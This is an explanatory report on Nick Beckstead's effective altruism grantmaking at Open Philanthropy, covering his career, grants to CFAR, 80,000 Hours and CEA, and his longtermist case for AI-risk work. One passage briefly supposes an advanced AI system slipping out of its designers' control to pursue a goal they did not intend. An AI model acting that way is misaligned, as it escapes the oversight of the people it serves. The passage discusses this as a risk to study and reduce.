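# Nick Beckstead's effective altruism grantmaking at Open Philanthropy

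## Beckstead's role and the programme he led

Nick Beckstead is a philosopher who created and led Open Philanthropy's programme for funding effective altruism organisations. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, began funding these organisations through the programme in 2016. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and community of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and who try to follow them. One aim of Beckstead's grants was to bring capable people into work on global catastrophic risks, which are dangers that could cause worldwide harm or derail civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled advanced AI.

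Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and was its chief executive for years. The organisation began as GiveWell Labs, a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, and now operates as Coefficient Giving, according to an editor's note in Karnofsky's *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (2014). It became fully separate from GiveWell only in 2017, as Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, so Beckstead made his first effective altruism grants while the two were still one organisation.

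Three recipients matter most. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and other services for the EA community. 80,000 Hours, which was part of CEA in 2017, publishes research and gives advice to help people do more good with their careers. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) holds workshops on techniques for reasoning better. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* describes CFAR as particularly interested in the talent pipeline for AI risk, meaning the steps by which people hear of the problem, prepare for it and take jobs working on it.

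80,000 Hours measured the career changes it influenced in its own unit, the impact-adjusted significant plan change (IASPC). One IASPC was supposed to be worth about as much as one Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities.

### From Rutgers to Open Philanthropy

Beckstead studied mathematics and philosophy at the University of Minnesota and then took a doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers. While working on the doctorate, he helped to start Giving What We Can's first chapter in the United States. He pledged half of his after-tax income, rather than the usual tenth, for the rest of his working life to charities that fight global poverty cost-effectively. His 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, however, defended a form of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily,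 or most heavily, in choosing what to do now. He then became a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His research dealt with existential risk, population ethics and decision theory, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Nick Beckstead*.

Karnofsky wrote in October 2014 that Beckstead, then still at Oxford, was doing "shallow investigations" (short first looks) of possible catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy on contract and would join full-time that December. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* describes him as "new at the beginning of 2015", which fits a December start.

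Beckstead always had other work besides effective altruism. During 2015 he helped choose causes in the life sciences, and by May 2016 his title was Program Officer for Scientific Research. In 2016 he also worked on AI risk. Karnofsky planned for himself and Beckstead to spend significant time on it alongside Daniel Dewey, who worked on it full-time, and accepted that this would leave less capacity for choosing other causes. Beckstead was the investigator for a $100,000 grant to the Future of Life Institute, an organisation working on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy intended most of that money for running a call for proposals in technical research on AI risk. A central topic in such research is AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend.

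By the autumn of 2017, Beckstead was dividing his time mainly between biology and grants to the EA community, including the part of it most interested in existential risk, as he told Wiblin (2017) in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*. So the effective altruism programme had perhaps half of one senior person's time in the year it became a focus area. The largest bets on the science side were Target Malaria, which researches gene drives to eliminate malaria, the meat-substitute company Impossible Foods, and Ed Boyden's neuroscience laboratory at MIT.

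### From "agnostic" to a focus area

In October 2015 Open Philanthropy explained on the Effective Altruism Forum, the community's main discussion site, why it was not funding organisations that promote effective altruism. It had made one small grant to such an organisation and planned few more. The main obstacle was staff time. Many groups wanted money, and the few people who could plausibly lead the work could also do many other jobs for Open Philanthropy.

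Funding EA organisations also created a conflict of interest. Some of them heavily promoted GiveWell's recommendations, so funding them would benefit GiveWell whether or not it benefited the world.

Open Philanthropy also thought that other donors knew these organisations well and already met most of their needs. If a large funder started giving, those donors might give less, leaving the charities dependent on fewer sources of money. This concern involves counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant or organisation. A grant that only replaces another donor's money has little counterfactual impact. Open Philanthropy called itself "generally agnostic" about such grants and said it had not studied the opportunities enough to hold strong views.

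The position changed within months. In his plans for 2016, Karnofsky wrote of a "strong possibility" of grants to help the EA community grow, and said that Beckstead, who had "strong connections and context in this community", would lead the work. This partly solved the staffing problem, since Beckstead was already on staff, but it didn't address the conflict of interest.

The programme's first-year sums were small compared with Open Philanthropy's total of over $100 million for all causes, according to Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017*. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1 million to Founders Pledge, which asks technology entrepreneurs to promise charity part of the proceeds from selling their companies, and $1.4 million to CFAR and SPARC, a summer school for mathematically gifted teenagers. These figures exclude $500,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute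 and about $2 million for Beckstead's old employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Karnofsky classed as AI risk but also discussed under effective altruism.

Karnofsky listed effective altruism among the focus areas for 2017, the causes that Open Philanthropy deliberately prioritised. He expected a quiet year because he thought Open Philanthropy would have covered most of the major opportunities once it completed the grants it was preparing for CEA and 80,000 Hours. It recommended about $7.5 million in the area that year, and Karnofsky estimated that about half went to those two organisations. AI risk received about $40 million in the same year, including a single grant of $30 million to OpenAI.

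### How a grant came about

A staff member called the grant investigator first examined a possible grant and recommended it for approval. In 2016, Tuna and Karnofsky then made the decision. Karnofsky explained in a footnote that when Open Philanthropy wrote that it had "recommended" a grant, both steps were complete, though payment usually still depended on a signed agreement and due diligence. Many of the grants were for general support, which recipients could spend on any of their work.

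Afterwards Open Philanthropy published a page on the grant. Usually the investigator reviewed this page but did not write it, and the recipient's staff also saw it before publication. The pages are therefore good evidence of the official reasons for a grant, but weaker evidence of how frank the internal discussion was.

The grant to SPARC is a small example of the process. In May 2016, Open Philanthropy gave SPARC $304,000 over two years, through CFAR. SPARC's budget the year before was about $90,000, and most of the people running it were volunteers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, then graduate students in computer science and AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, Beckstead talked with the staff about the programme, its finances and its plans. The grant was meant to pay for alumni events and half the salary of a full-time logistics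 manager, and to let the school build a reserve.

Open Philanthropy conceded that a three-year-old course for high school students gave it little to measure. It relied on its high opinion of several instructors, the evident talent of the students, and the hope that some of them would come to care about effective altruism and AI risk. Its main reservation was that CFAR would supervise the new manager, because it had doubts about CFAR's own management. It listed follow-up questions about who got the job, how much time the post saved the instructors, and how corporate fundraising had gone, but none directly about what the students went on to do, which was the main reason for the grant.

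### His other grants

Besides the grants to CEA, 80,000 Hours and CFAR itself, Beckstead was involved in several other grants in the field. The amounts for Founders Pledge and the Global Priorities Institute include changes that Open Philanthropy made in 2019.

| Recipient | Amount | Investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge, renewal | $5,222,653 over three years | Beckstead |
| Global Priorities Institute | $3,112,969 over five years | Beckstead |
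| Effective Altruism Foundation | $1,000,000 over two years | Beckstead and Claire Zabel |
| European Summer Program on Rationality | $340,000 over two years | Beckstead |
| SPARC (2016) | $304,000 over two years | None named; Beckstead spoke with the staff |

Both large grants date from February 2018. The Global Priorities Institute is an Oxford research centre in philosophy and economics that studies how to do as much good as possible. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* lists three early-career research fellows and two operations staff among the planned uses of the money. Good Ventures described the 2016 grant to Founders Pledge as intended to help it expand into Germany, France and Sweden. In 2018, Open Philanthropy found that pledges had grown but that the European expansion had fallen short, and that the charity had turned to the United States and Canada.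 Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at about five times the original size.

Open Philanthropy's grant to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a group concerned above all with preventing future suffering, was partly meant to influence the foundation. Open Philanthropy said it had "felt ambivalent" about the foundation's work, and that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage a form of longtermism with more emphasis on goals that different value systems share. The European summer school, which received its grant in May 2017, took about 40 students aged 16 to 19 and was partly modelled on SPARC.

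In March 2018 Open Philanthropy gave CEA $5 million for a fund that Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, would distribute at his own discretion. Open Philanthropy names Karnofsky as the investigator, though the grant looks like one of Beckstead's. The hypothesis was that Shulman could allocate this first $5 million better than Open Philanthropy could allocate its last $5 million.

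### The changing name

In May 2017, Good Ventures' *CFAR — European Summer Program on Rationality* gave the programme's purpose as "growing and empowering the effective altruism community". By 2021, Open Philanthropy was describing a CEA grant as part of its work to expand the community of people researching humanity's long-run future. The team was called Longtermist EA Movement-Building in March 2022, when Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that it aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people able and motivated to work on longtermist priorities, not to make progress on those priorities directly. That August, Rose (2022) called the same area Longtermist Effective Altruism Community Growth in *Open Philanthropy is still seeking proposals for outreach and community-building projects*. It was later called Global Catastrophic Risks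 Capacity Building, a name that no longer mentioned effective altruism.

This partly reflected a real division of labour. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy launched a separate programme for charitable giving and careers focused on global health and wellbeing, with a budget of $10 million for its first twelve months, according to its *Effective Giving and Careers*. The older team kept catastrophic risk. The interest in AI risk was there from the start, as the SPARC grant shows, so the new name describes some of Beckstead's early grants quite well. But it fits others badly, such as the 2018 Founders Pledge renewal, which the grants database now files under catastrophic risks although Open Philanthropy justified it at the time as support for effective altruism.

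### The handover

According to her official biography, Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, Zabel led the team from 2018 to 2024, which agrees with Open Philanthropy's February 2024 notice that she was stepping down after more than five years. She seems to have taken over from Beckstead gradually. He was the sole investigator for the large grants of February 2018, the two shared the Effective Altruism Foundation grant, and Open Philanthropy named only Zabel for the $510,000 renewal of the European summer school grant. By then Beckstead had apparently moved on to other work. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* describes him as leading "worldview investigations", which examined debatable beliefs behind the choice of causes, such as how soon transformative AI might arrive.

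From 2019 a Committee for Effective Altruism Support, made up of Open Philanthropy staff and outside advisers, decided how much many of the largest EA grantees would receive, so Zabel did not inherit the full power to set amounts. Each member read material from the organisations, discussed it with the other members and then divided a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these allocations, so nobody had to persuade a majority. If half the members would give a charity $2 million and half $4 million, it would receive $3 million.

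Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* gives reasons for the change that are relevant to the grants Beckstead had handled earlier. Staff had found it hard to judge how large each organisation's grant should be, and hard to know the organisations well enough to hold them to account, given how much of their funding Open Philanthropy provided. They added that individual donors sometimes seemed to believe Open Philanthropy had investigated more deeply than it had. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that the 2019 grants to 80,000 Hours and CEA went through the new procedure. The committee lasted until February 2022, when the two successor teams took over.

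Beckstead had left by then. He became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charity of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in about November 2021, though short biographies differ on the dates. He also ran the foundation's Future Fund. He resigned when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) describes him as having left. He was later policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. By February 2025, according to his personal page, *About Me*, he had founded the Secure AI Project, which develops and advocates policies to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced AI. He is its chief executive.

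## The case for bringing people into work on AI risk

Beckstead gave his reasons for this work mainly in his 2013 thesis and in his October 2017 interview with Wiblin. Put together, they make an argument with five steps:

1. Most of the value that humanity could ever create lies in the far future.
2. Some dangers that people face now could decide how that future goes.
3. Advanced AI and engineered pandemics deserve the most attention, because they are among the dangers most likely to derail civilisation and few people work on them.
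4. Money alone cannot do much about these dangers, because too few able people are ready to use it.
5. A funder should therefore help such people to find these problems and specialise in them.

Beckstead never set out the whole argument in this form. He defended the first two steps at length as a philosopher, but he gave much less evidence for the last two, which are closer to a grantmaker's observations.

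### How much the far future is worth

Beckstead (2013) argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* that what matters most, from a global perspective, is to do what is best in expectation for the path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. "In expectation" means weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

To estimate the value of the future, he divided history into long periods, such as centuries. He assumed that a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one, and that a period's value does not depend on when it comes or what happens in other periods. He also assumed that an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a benefit is worth a thousandth of that benefit. On these assumptions, a future with ten times as many equally good centuries is about ten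 times as valuable.

Beckstead put at least a 1% probability on humanity or its descendants surviving for a billion years. If they do, he put at least a 1% probability on their settling other planetary systems and surviving for 100 trillion years, about as long as some stars will burn. The expected length of the future is therefore at least:

0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years

Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would add 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Making the present century go twice as well would be worth one extra century. So the reduction in risk is at least 100 times better, leaving aside the later effects of a better century.

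Beckstead admitted that any particular probability here would be arbitrary, but his figure of 10 billion years would have to be 100 times too high for the two options to be equal. He also wrote that he was not very confident in his conclusion and only wanted readers to agree that it could well be true.

The assumption about expected value causes a harder problem. If there is no limit to how good an outcome can be, any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however tiny, outweighs any finite benefit. Beckstead called this "fanaticism" and had no solution, because every way of avoiding it conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. He advised people to keep relying on the argument but generally to ignore extremely far-fetched outcomes. This is sensible in practice, but he had no precise rule for which outcomes to ignore, and one donor's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe is also very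 small.

### Whether possible people count

The argument is also weaker if people who may never exist do not count. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody, so it is good to make people happier but not to create additional happy people. Human extinction would still be terrible for everyone alive at the time, but the loss of all later generations would not make it worse.

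Beckstead replied to Wiblin that if a wonderful future never comes about, nobody can raise a hand to say they lost out, because the people who would have enjoyed it do not exist. But almost everyone would call it an achievement to prevent a future full of terrible lives, even though nobody would exist to say they benefited.

A defender can answer that miserable lives make an outcome worse but happy lives don't make it better. In the thesis, Beckstead tested this asymmetric view on a future in which nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a few people have a disease that makes their lives not worth living. On this view, only those few lives affect the outcome's value, so an empty world would be better.

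Milder views give possible people some weight, but less than other people. Halving the value of the far future hardly affects Beckstead's argument, because the numbers are so large. A much lower weight can imply that it is slightly bad to have a child who would very probably be happy, which is hard to believe. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 and a miserable one −100, and that only 5% of the value of a possible happy life counts, while misery counts in full. If a child has a 95% chance of the happy life and a 5% chance of the miserable one, the expected value of having the child is 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25.

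These cases are serious objections to the simpler person-affecting views, but Beckstead accepted that his own view has a problem too. Imagine that a philanthropist could either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. If possible people count fully, it is hard to avoid concluding that the philanthropist should pay for the children, and most people would find that wrong.

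Later work has tried to make the conclusion depend less on this dispute. In an argument he made for the Global Priorities Project, Beckstead started from the idea that saving resources for future generations is clearly important, and more important the more people will need them. By analogy, if humanity survives for a very long time, it matters enormously that its path is good. This argument is easier to accept, but it supports improving the future more than preventing extinction. In *What does the future ask of us?*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argued that the long-run future can matter overwhelmingly even on the asymmetric view, given a further assumption. On that view, though, the natural aim is to prevent future suffering, and preventing extinction could even be harmful.

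For AI risk in particular, I think less depends on the dispute than the philosophy suggests.

A catastrophe within a few decades would kill many people alive today, and every person-affecting view counts them. A large, near-term risk would therefore justify a lot of work under any of these views. Beckstead needs to appeal to the far future only for the stronger claim that even a one-in-a-million reduction in risk outweighs almost everything else.

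### Whether anyone can affect so distant a future

In *The Case for Longtermism*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that the far future is important but considers the difficulty of influencing it the most serious objection. Forecasts tend to be less accurate the further ahead they extend, and small changes now could have large effects later that nobody can foresee.

Beckstead replied that the objector would have to believe people can do almost nothing about nuclear war, asteroids, pandemics or AI. One person may feel powerless, but he found it quite believable that thousands of people working on pandemics could help the world detect outbreaks earlier and produce vaccines faster. His thesis also includes examples of past success, such as tracking most of the large asteroids near Earth and reducing stocks of nuclear weapons.

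The reply does not require anyone to forecast the distant future, because preventing an existential catastrophe only requires understanding the next few decades. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* explains that such a catastrophe could happen in our own time and would rule out any recovery, and that people could prevent it by acting together.

This works best for asteroids, because astronomers can count them and calculate their orbits. Beckstead conceded that it is harder to tell whether work on AI or pandemics is useful. He imagined an objector calling the probabilities "super made up", and he had no detailed answer. His reply also shows only that people can change the risk, and they could make it worse. Critics later said the grants had done so by speeding up AI.

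### The two dangers from AI

Beckstead chose among catastrophic risks by asking how likely each was to derail civilisation, how much money and talent it already attracted, and how much more could be done about it. AI and pandemics ranked highest. He believed Open Philanthropy was already the largest foundation funding work on either.

He described two dangers from AI. The first is loss of control, in which a very powerful system, or a group of them, pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The second is concentration of power, in which the system does what its users want, but they want something bad for the world and their lead in AI gives them the power to get it.

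The dangers can also make each other worse. If alignment is difficult, developers need time to solve it. But if each group fears what its rivals would do with powerful AI, none of them wants to slow down.

Concentration of power can do lasting harm without killing anyone. Beckstead's thesis allows for this, because he rejected the idea that preventing existential catastrophe should be the only goal. Smaller but permanent changes to values or institutions could matter as much and might be easier to bring about. *Beyond Existential Risk* similarly argues that events this century might lock in values, institutions and the distribution of resources indefinitely.

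In 2017 Beckstead did not expect powerful AI within a couple of decades, but he thought the possibility was important enough to prepare for. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

Beckstead guessed that faster economic growth was good on balance, partly because he hoped that powerful AI would solve many of the other problems, but he called this view very debatable. Faster progress reduces the total risk from threats such as nuclear war, which builds up every year until society reaches a safer state. It also leaves less time to prepare for risks that arrive with new technologies.

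### Why people were scarcer than money

When Wiblin asked where Open Philanthropy struggled most to find people, Beckstead first named AI strategy, the study of how companies and governments should proceed once someone can build very powerful AI. A good plan would have to deal with both loss of control and concentration of power, and the main companies and states would have to accept it. Beckstead said the EA community had focused on the technical problem of alignment and given much less thought to the political problem. He still thought technical work needed far more attention than it got.

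He recommended several kinds of career:

- People with strong quantitative skills and an interest in AI safety could go into machine learning. He suggested Google Brain's residency, a training programme at one of Google's AI laboratories, as a quicker way in than a doctorate.
- AI strategy needed people with good judgement and an interest in institutions and politics. They did not need to be mathematical, and he knew of no standard degree for it.
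- He wanted more people in US government jobs relevant to AI. His model was Jason Matheny, then head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, but he could not say which departments mattered most.
- Effective altruism organisations needed staff who had studied a serious subject well and debated the community's ideas in person.

For biosecurity he suggested either policy work or a doctorate in a field such as immunology.

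Some of this advice is vague, which supports Beckstead's point that AI strategy was too new to have a standard route into it. But his evidence for the shortage was mainly his own experience of looking for people. The interview was also friendly. Beckstead was a trustee of CEA, which then included 80,000 Hours, and Wiblin introduced him as "my boss, in a sense".

### Targeted and broad efforts

Funding a community is an indirect way to reduce a specific risk. Beckstead had been thinking about how to choose between indirect and direct approaches since at least July 2013, when he gave a talk called *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. A targeted effort prepares for a particular problem, such as an asteroid that might hit Earth, which astronomers look for. Broad efforts, such as better education and more accurate political forecasting, improve society's ability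 to handle many problems, including ones nobody has thought of.

His thesis left open which kind was better. Broad efforts depend on ripple effects, the long chains of consequences of ordinary good works, and Beckstead thought nobody knew how large these were. Taking them seriously led him to write that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more.

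By 2017 Beckstead had come to favour targeted efforts, partly because the arguments about AI had survived years of debate. He had once suspected that better-informed people knew of some "secret argument" that AI was less important than it seemed, but he never heard one. He also thought targeted efforts were more neglected than goals such as faster economic growth, which many people already want and every company that wants to succeed works towards.

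The first reason is weaker than the second. Not hearing a good objection is some evidence that there isn't one, but Beckstead spent much of his time among people who already took AI risk seriously.

Beckstead placed promoting effective altruism "somewhere in between", since the community might do some of each. Its members can work on a specific danger such as AI and move to another problem if the evidence changes. While writing about the far future, Beckstead was also helping Giving What We Can, which then concentrated on poverty. He did so partly because he hoped that a growing EA community would eventually help with existential risk.

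The best alternative to this plan is to improve institutions directly. Beckstead called it plausible that the future depends most on whether powerful countries have competent governments and reasonable public debate. He thought the right choice depends on how large the catastrophic risks are, how far people can reduce them, and how well the future would go without a catastrophe. People should choose targeted efforts if they think we can anticipate some of the main dangers, and broad efforts, such as improving institutions, if they don't.

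Beckstead's appeal to neglect is his least decisive reply. Neglect is a good reason to expect the next person or dollar to do more for AI safety than for economic growth, but a weaker reason to prefer AI safety to better forecasting or government decision-making, both of which he listed among the good options.

### A small community of specialists

Wiblin asked whether effective altruism should try to attract hundreds of millions of people who each contribute a little more, or perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands who contribute a lot. Beckstead chose the smaller community for now, but wanted to keep the option of a larger one.

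His reason was that effective altruism had no good way to use large numbers of people. He compared it with Teach for America, which can give thousands of graduates the same clear job, teaching in US schools. Some of them go on to change education policy. The nearest equivalent in effective altruism was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. But the most valuable work, such as AI strategy, had few standard jobs and did not need thousands of people.

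He therefore wanted more people to work on these problems full-time and become experts. He had concluded from biographies of people who achieved great things that people rarely have a very large impact through a side project. He wanted the community to include good managers and operations staff as well as researchers.

The argument fits the shortage Beckstead described, but it depends on choosing the right people and the right problems. A small group of specialists who share a mistaken view can all waste their careers. His preference for scepticism and debate offers some protection, but open disagreement is harder when one funder supports much of the community.

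### How Karnofsky came to agree

Beckstead could recommend grants but needed Karnofsky's approval. In October 2015, Open Philanthropy had raised concerns about staff time, conflicts of interest and other donors. It had also argued that it was best placed to apply effective altruist values to causes that were not about effective altruism, and it wanted to learn which causes most needed people before it paid to recruit them. It feared that people in the community would stop being honest critics if they were seeking its money, and that grants might spread messages it disliked. One of Karnofsky's examples was the claim that global poverty is a "rounding error" compared with other causes.

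In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had become an advocate of funding both AI risk and effective altruism organisations. He gave a fuller account in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

Karnofsky first heard the case for AI risk in 2007. Few AI experts supported it, and he assumed the rest had good reasons they had not bothered to publish. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in the field and found that most of their colleagues had not thought about the question. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted wide interest, the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing.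 He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

This also changed his opinion of the EA community. He had thought that many of its members drew strange conclusions from simple logic and had achieved little, but he now credited them with noticing AI risk early. He also found that Open Philanthropy's own research had led it to several causes the community already favoured, including farm animal welfare and biosecurity. He came to see the community as the closest thing the organisation had to a "peer group", and argued that supporting people who share a funder's values is one of the best things a philanthropist can do.

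Third, Karnofsky became less sceptical of projects in which people could not try something, measure the result and adjust. He had been very sceptical of them, but when he read about the history of philanthropy and science, he found many successes that seemed to come mainly from careful reasoning. He mentioned Bell Labs and the US defence research agency DARPA as institutions that had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He still thought that the EA community gave feedback too little weight. His change of view mattered for Beckstead's programme because a grant that helps someone start a career in AI safety may show no clear result for years.

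These three changes are not independent evidence. Karnofsky's new view of AI risk made him trust the community more, and that trust made him take its arguments about AI more seriously, as he acknowledged. He also shared a house with Beckstead, who had introduced him to some of the community's ideas, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence.

His new beliefs also do not fully explain why the policy changed when it did. He already regarded AI alignment as a real problem by early 2015, months before Open Philanthropy explained why it was not funding EA organisations. A more practical change came later, when he became convinced that Beckstead could run the programme without spending much time on it.

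The conflict of interest over groups that promoted GiveWell remained. In 2016 Karnofsky cited the donors, attention and job candidates that the effective altruism community had brought to GiveWell and Open Philanthropy as signs of the community's success. But he thought it was too early to know how much effective altruism organisations had accomplished.

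## Three grants and what they achieved

Beckstead was the investigator for the first large grants to CFAR, 80,000 Hours and CEA. He also investigated their 2018 renewals, one of them with a colleague. The six grants totaled about $8.9 million.

| Recipient | First grant | Renewal in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| CFAR | $1,035,000 (2016) | $1,000,000 |
| 80,000 Hours | $1,125,000 (2017) | $510,000 |
| CEA | $2,500,000 (2017) | £2,000,000 (about $2,688,000) |

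Open Philanthropy gave AI risk as a main reason only for the CFAR grant. It justified the first CEA grant largely by the money people had pledged to charity, and it did not mention AI when it explained the 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours.

### CFAR

Open Philanthropy funded CFAR in 2016 even though it judged the charity's management and operations to be below its usual standard. It had seen only limited improvement in two years. But it believed CFAR had already drawn talented people into work on AI risk, and that lack of money was one reason CFAR hadn't fixed its weaknesses. About 70% of the grant, $360,000 a year, was for organisational improvements such as higher salaries, an operations employee and outside accountants. Another $120,000 was for EuroSPARC, a pilot European version of SPARC.

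The evidence that CFAR changed careers consisted of a few cases. Comments by physicist Max Tegmark suggested that its workshops had played a significant role in founding the Future of Life Institute. The founder of Wave, a company that makes it cheaper to send money abroad, described CFAR as influential in the company's success. In 2015 CFAR ran a summer programme that seemed to help the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI safety, recruit researchers.

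The case based on MIRI soon looked weaker. When Open Philanthropy decided on the CFAR grant, it guessed that extra researchers at MIRI might be quite valuable. It then completed an evaluation of MIRI, with Beckstead as the primary investigator. Technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed recent MIRI results, and Dewey spent about 100 hours studying the research. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff so it could judge what one more researcher would add.

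Open Philanthropy concluded that the five results together were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It also thought, more tentatively, that this line of research could do little to reduce AI risk compared with other approaches. CFAR's recruiting for MIRI is only as valuable as the work the recruits do there, so Open Philanthropy substantially lowered its estimate of what that recruiting had achieved.

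A year later, a leading machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), this review was a large part of the reason for giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, though Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research overall. Because the value of MIRI's research remained uncertain, even a perfect count of the people CFAR sent to MIRI would not settle how much good CFAR had done.

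Open Philanthropy had another worry about recruitment. The field needed people with experience in machine learning, and CFAR might mainly attract people without it.

By January 2018 CFAR had largely met its milestones for organisational improvement, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*. Open Philanthropy renewed its support and said it would now judge CFAR mainly on evidence that its programmes improved people's careers. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $375,000, with Zabel as investigator. It called this an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operating costs, but did not explain why it was ending its support. Perhaps CFAR had not produced enough evidence of better careers, but a change in Open Philanthropy's priorities would explain the exit equally well.

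### 80,000 Hours

The 2017 grant to 80,000 Hours was for hiring, marketing and raising salaries by about 30%. The case for it depended mostly on career changes. Open Philanthropy (2017) reported that 80,000 Hours had counted about 1,500 "impact-adjusted significant plan changes" since 2011, about 900 of them in 2016. To get these totals, 80,000 Hours rated each career change 0.1, 1 or 10 and added up the ratings.

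80,000 Hours told Open Philanthropy that it had spent about £472 per IASPC. 80,000 Hours also published a rounded version of the calculation:

£700,000 ÷ 1,500 = about £470

Beckstead was fairly confident that at least half of the IASPCs were meaningful and valuable. His view came partly from spot checks of the records and partly from following the organisation for years. If only half were real, each real one cost:

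£472 ÷ 0.5 = £944

If more than half were real, each IASPC cost less than £944. Even £944, about $1,200 at the exchange rate of the time, looks cheap if an IASPC is really worth as much as a pledge. Giving What We Can had estimated that each pledge led to $60,000 in extra donations to top charities. 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017) also used a more cautious figure of $20,000, which is still about 17 times the cost.

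But the £944 upper limit covers only the money spent and leaves out what the staff could have done instead. 80,000 Hours counted about 28 person-years of work, including by interns and volunteers, and its team estimated that each of them could otherwise have donated about £18,000 a year. Including these forgone donations brings the total cost to about £1.2 million, or about £1,600 per IASPC if half are real.

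Open Philanthropy also believed that a significant portion of the IASPCs came from people who would have made similar career changes at about the same time without 80,000 Hours, because of other parts of the EA community.

Open Philanthropy criticized how 80,000 Hours presented its results, saying that some documents seemed "salesy" and claimed more credit than was reasonable. Many of the most significant successes had come from networking, which Open Philanthropy doubted 80,000 Hours could do on a larger scale.

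This last criticism is serious because a few people accounted for most of the estimated value. In December 2017, 80,000 Hours valued all its recorded career changes at about $55.8 million, meaning it judged them as useful as that much extra money for other good projects. One person's change accounted for $20 million of this (plausible range $700,000 to $60 million), and the top ten accounted for 63%. The average cost per IASPC is therefore a poor guide to whether another grant would produce another such person.

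Open Philanthropy announced in advance how it would set the 2018 grant. It would give the smallest of three amounts:

- $1.25 million
- what 80,000 Hours raised from other donors in 2017
- what 80,000 Hours needed to have $3.75 million in the bank

Open Philanthropy expected to give 80,000 Hours between $750,000 and $1.25 million. The smallest of several amounts set the size of the grant, and this turned out to be the money from other donors, so Open Philanthropy gave $510,000. Matching other donors gave 80,000 Hours a reason to keep them, which partly addressed Open Philanthropy's earlier concern that a large funder would drive them away. The match may have been so low because 80,000 Hours had reached its fundraising target in March 2017 and did not need to raise money for the rest of the year.

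### CEA

Open Philanthropy's argument for CEA was mainly about donations. CEA ran Giving What We Can, whose members had pledged about $1.4 billion by April 2017. Some members will not keep their pledges, and others would have given anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017) therefore counted only $150 million, a relatively low estimate of the donations to effective charities that would not have happened without CEA. CEA had spent less than $5 million in its entire history:

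$150 million ÷ $5 million = 30

On this estimate, every dollar CEA spent would lead to at least $30 in extra donations. But the estimate was probably not independent of Giving What We Can's own figures, because $150 million divided among about 2,500 members is $60,000 each, the same amount Giving What We Can had estimated.

The ratio also describes past work, and Open Philanthropy expected further money to do somewhat less good. The best numerical evidence for the grant was about recruiting new pledgers, which CEA had stopped concentrating on in mid-January 2017, two months before the grant.

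Open Philanthropy also valued the people CEA had brought into the community. Beckstead believed that a large majority of the money and talent had gone to substantially better projects than it otherwise would have. He based this on a survey of pledgers, conversations with people who had joined, and an assumption that when thoughtful people change their plans after hearing reasonable arguments, the change is usually for the better. That assumption is plausible, but whether the new plans were better is part of what a grantmaker would want to find out.

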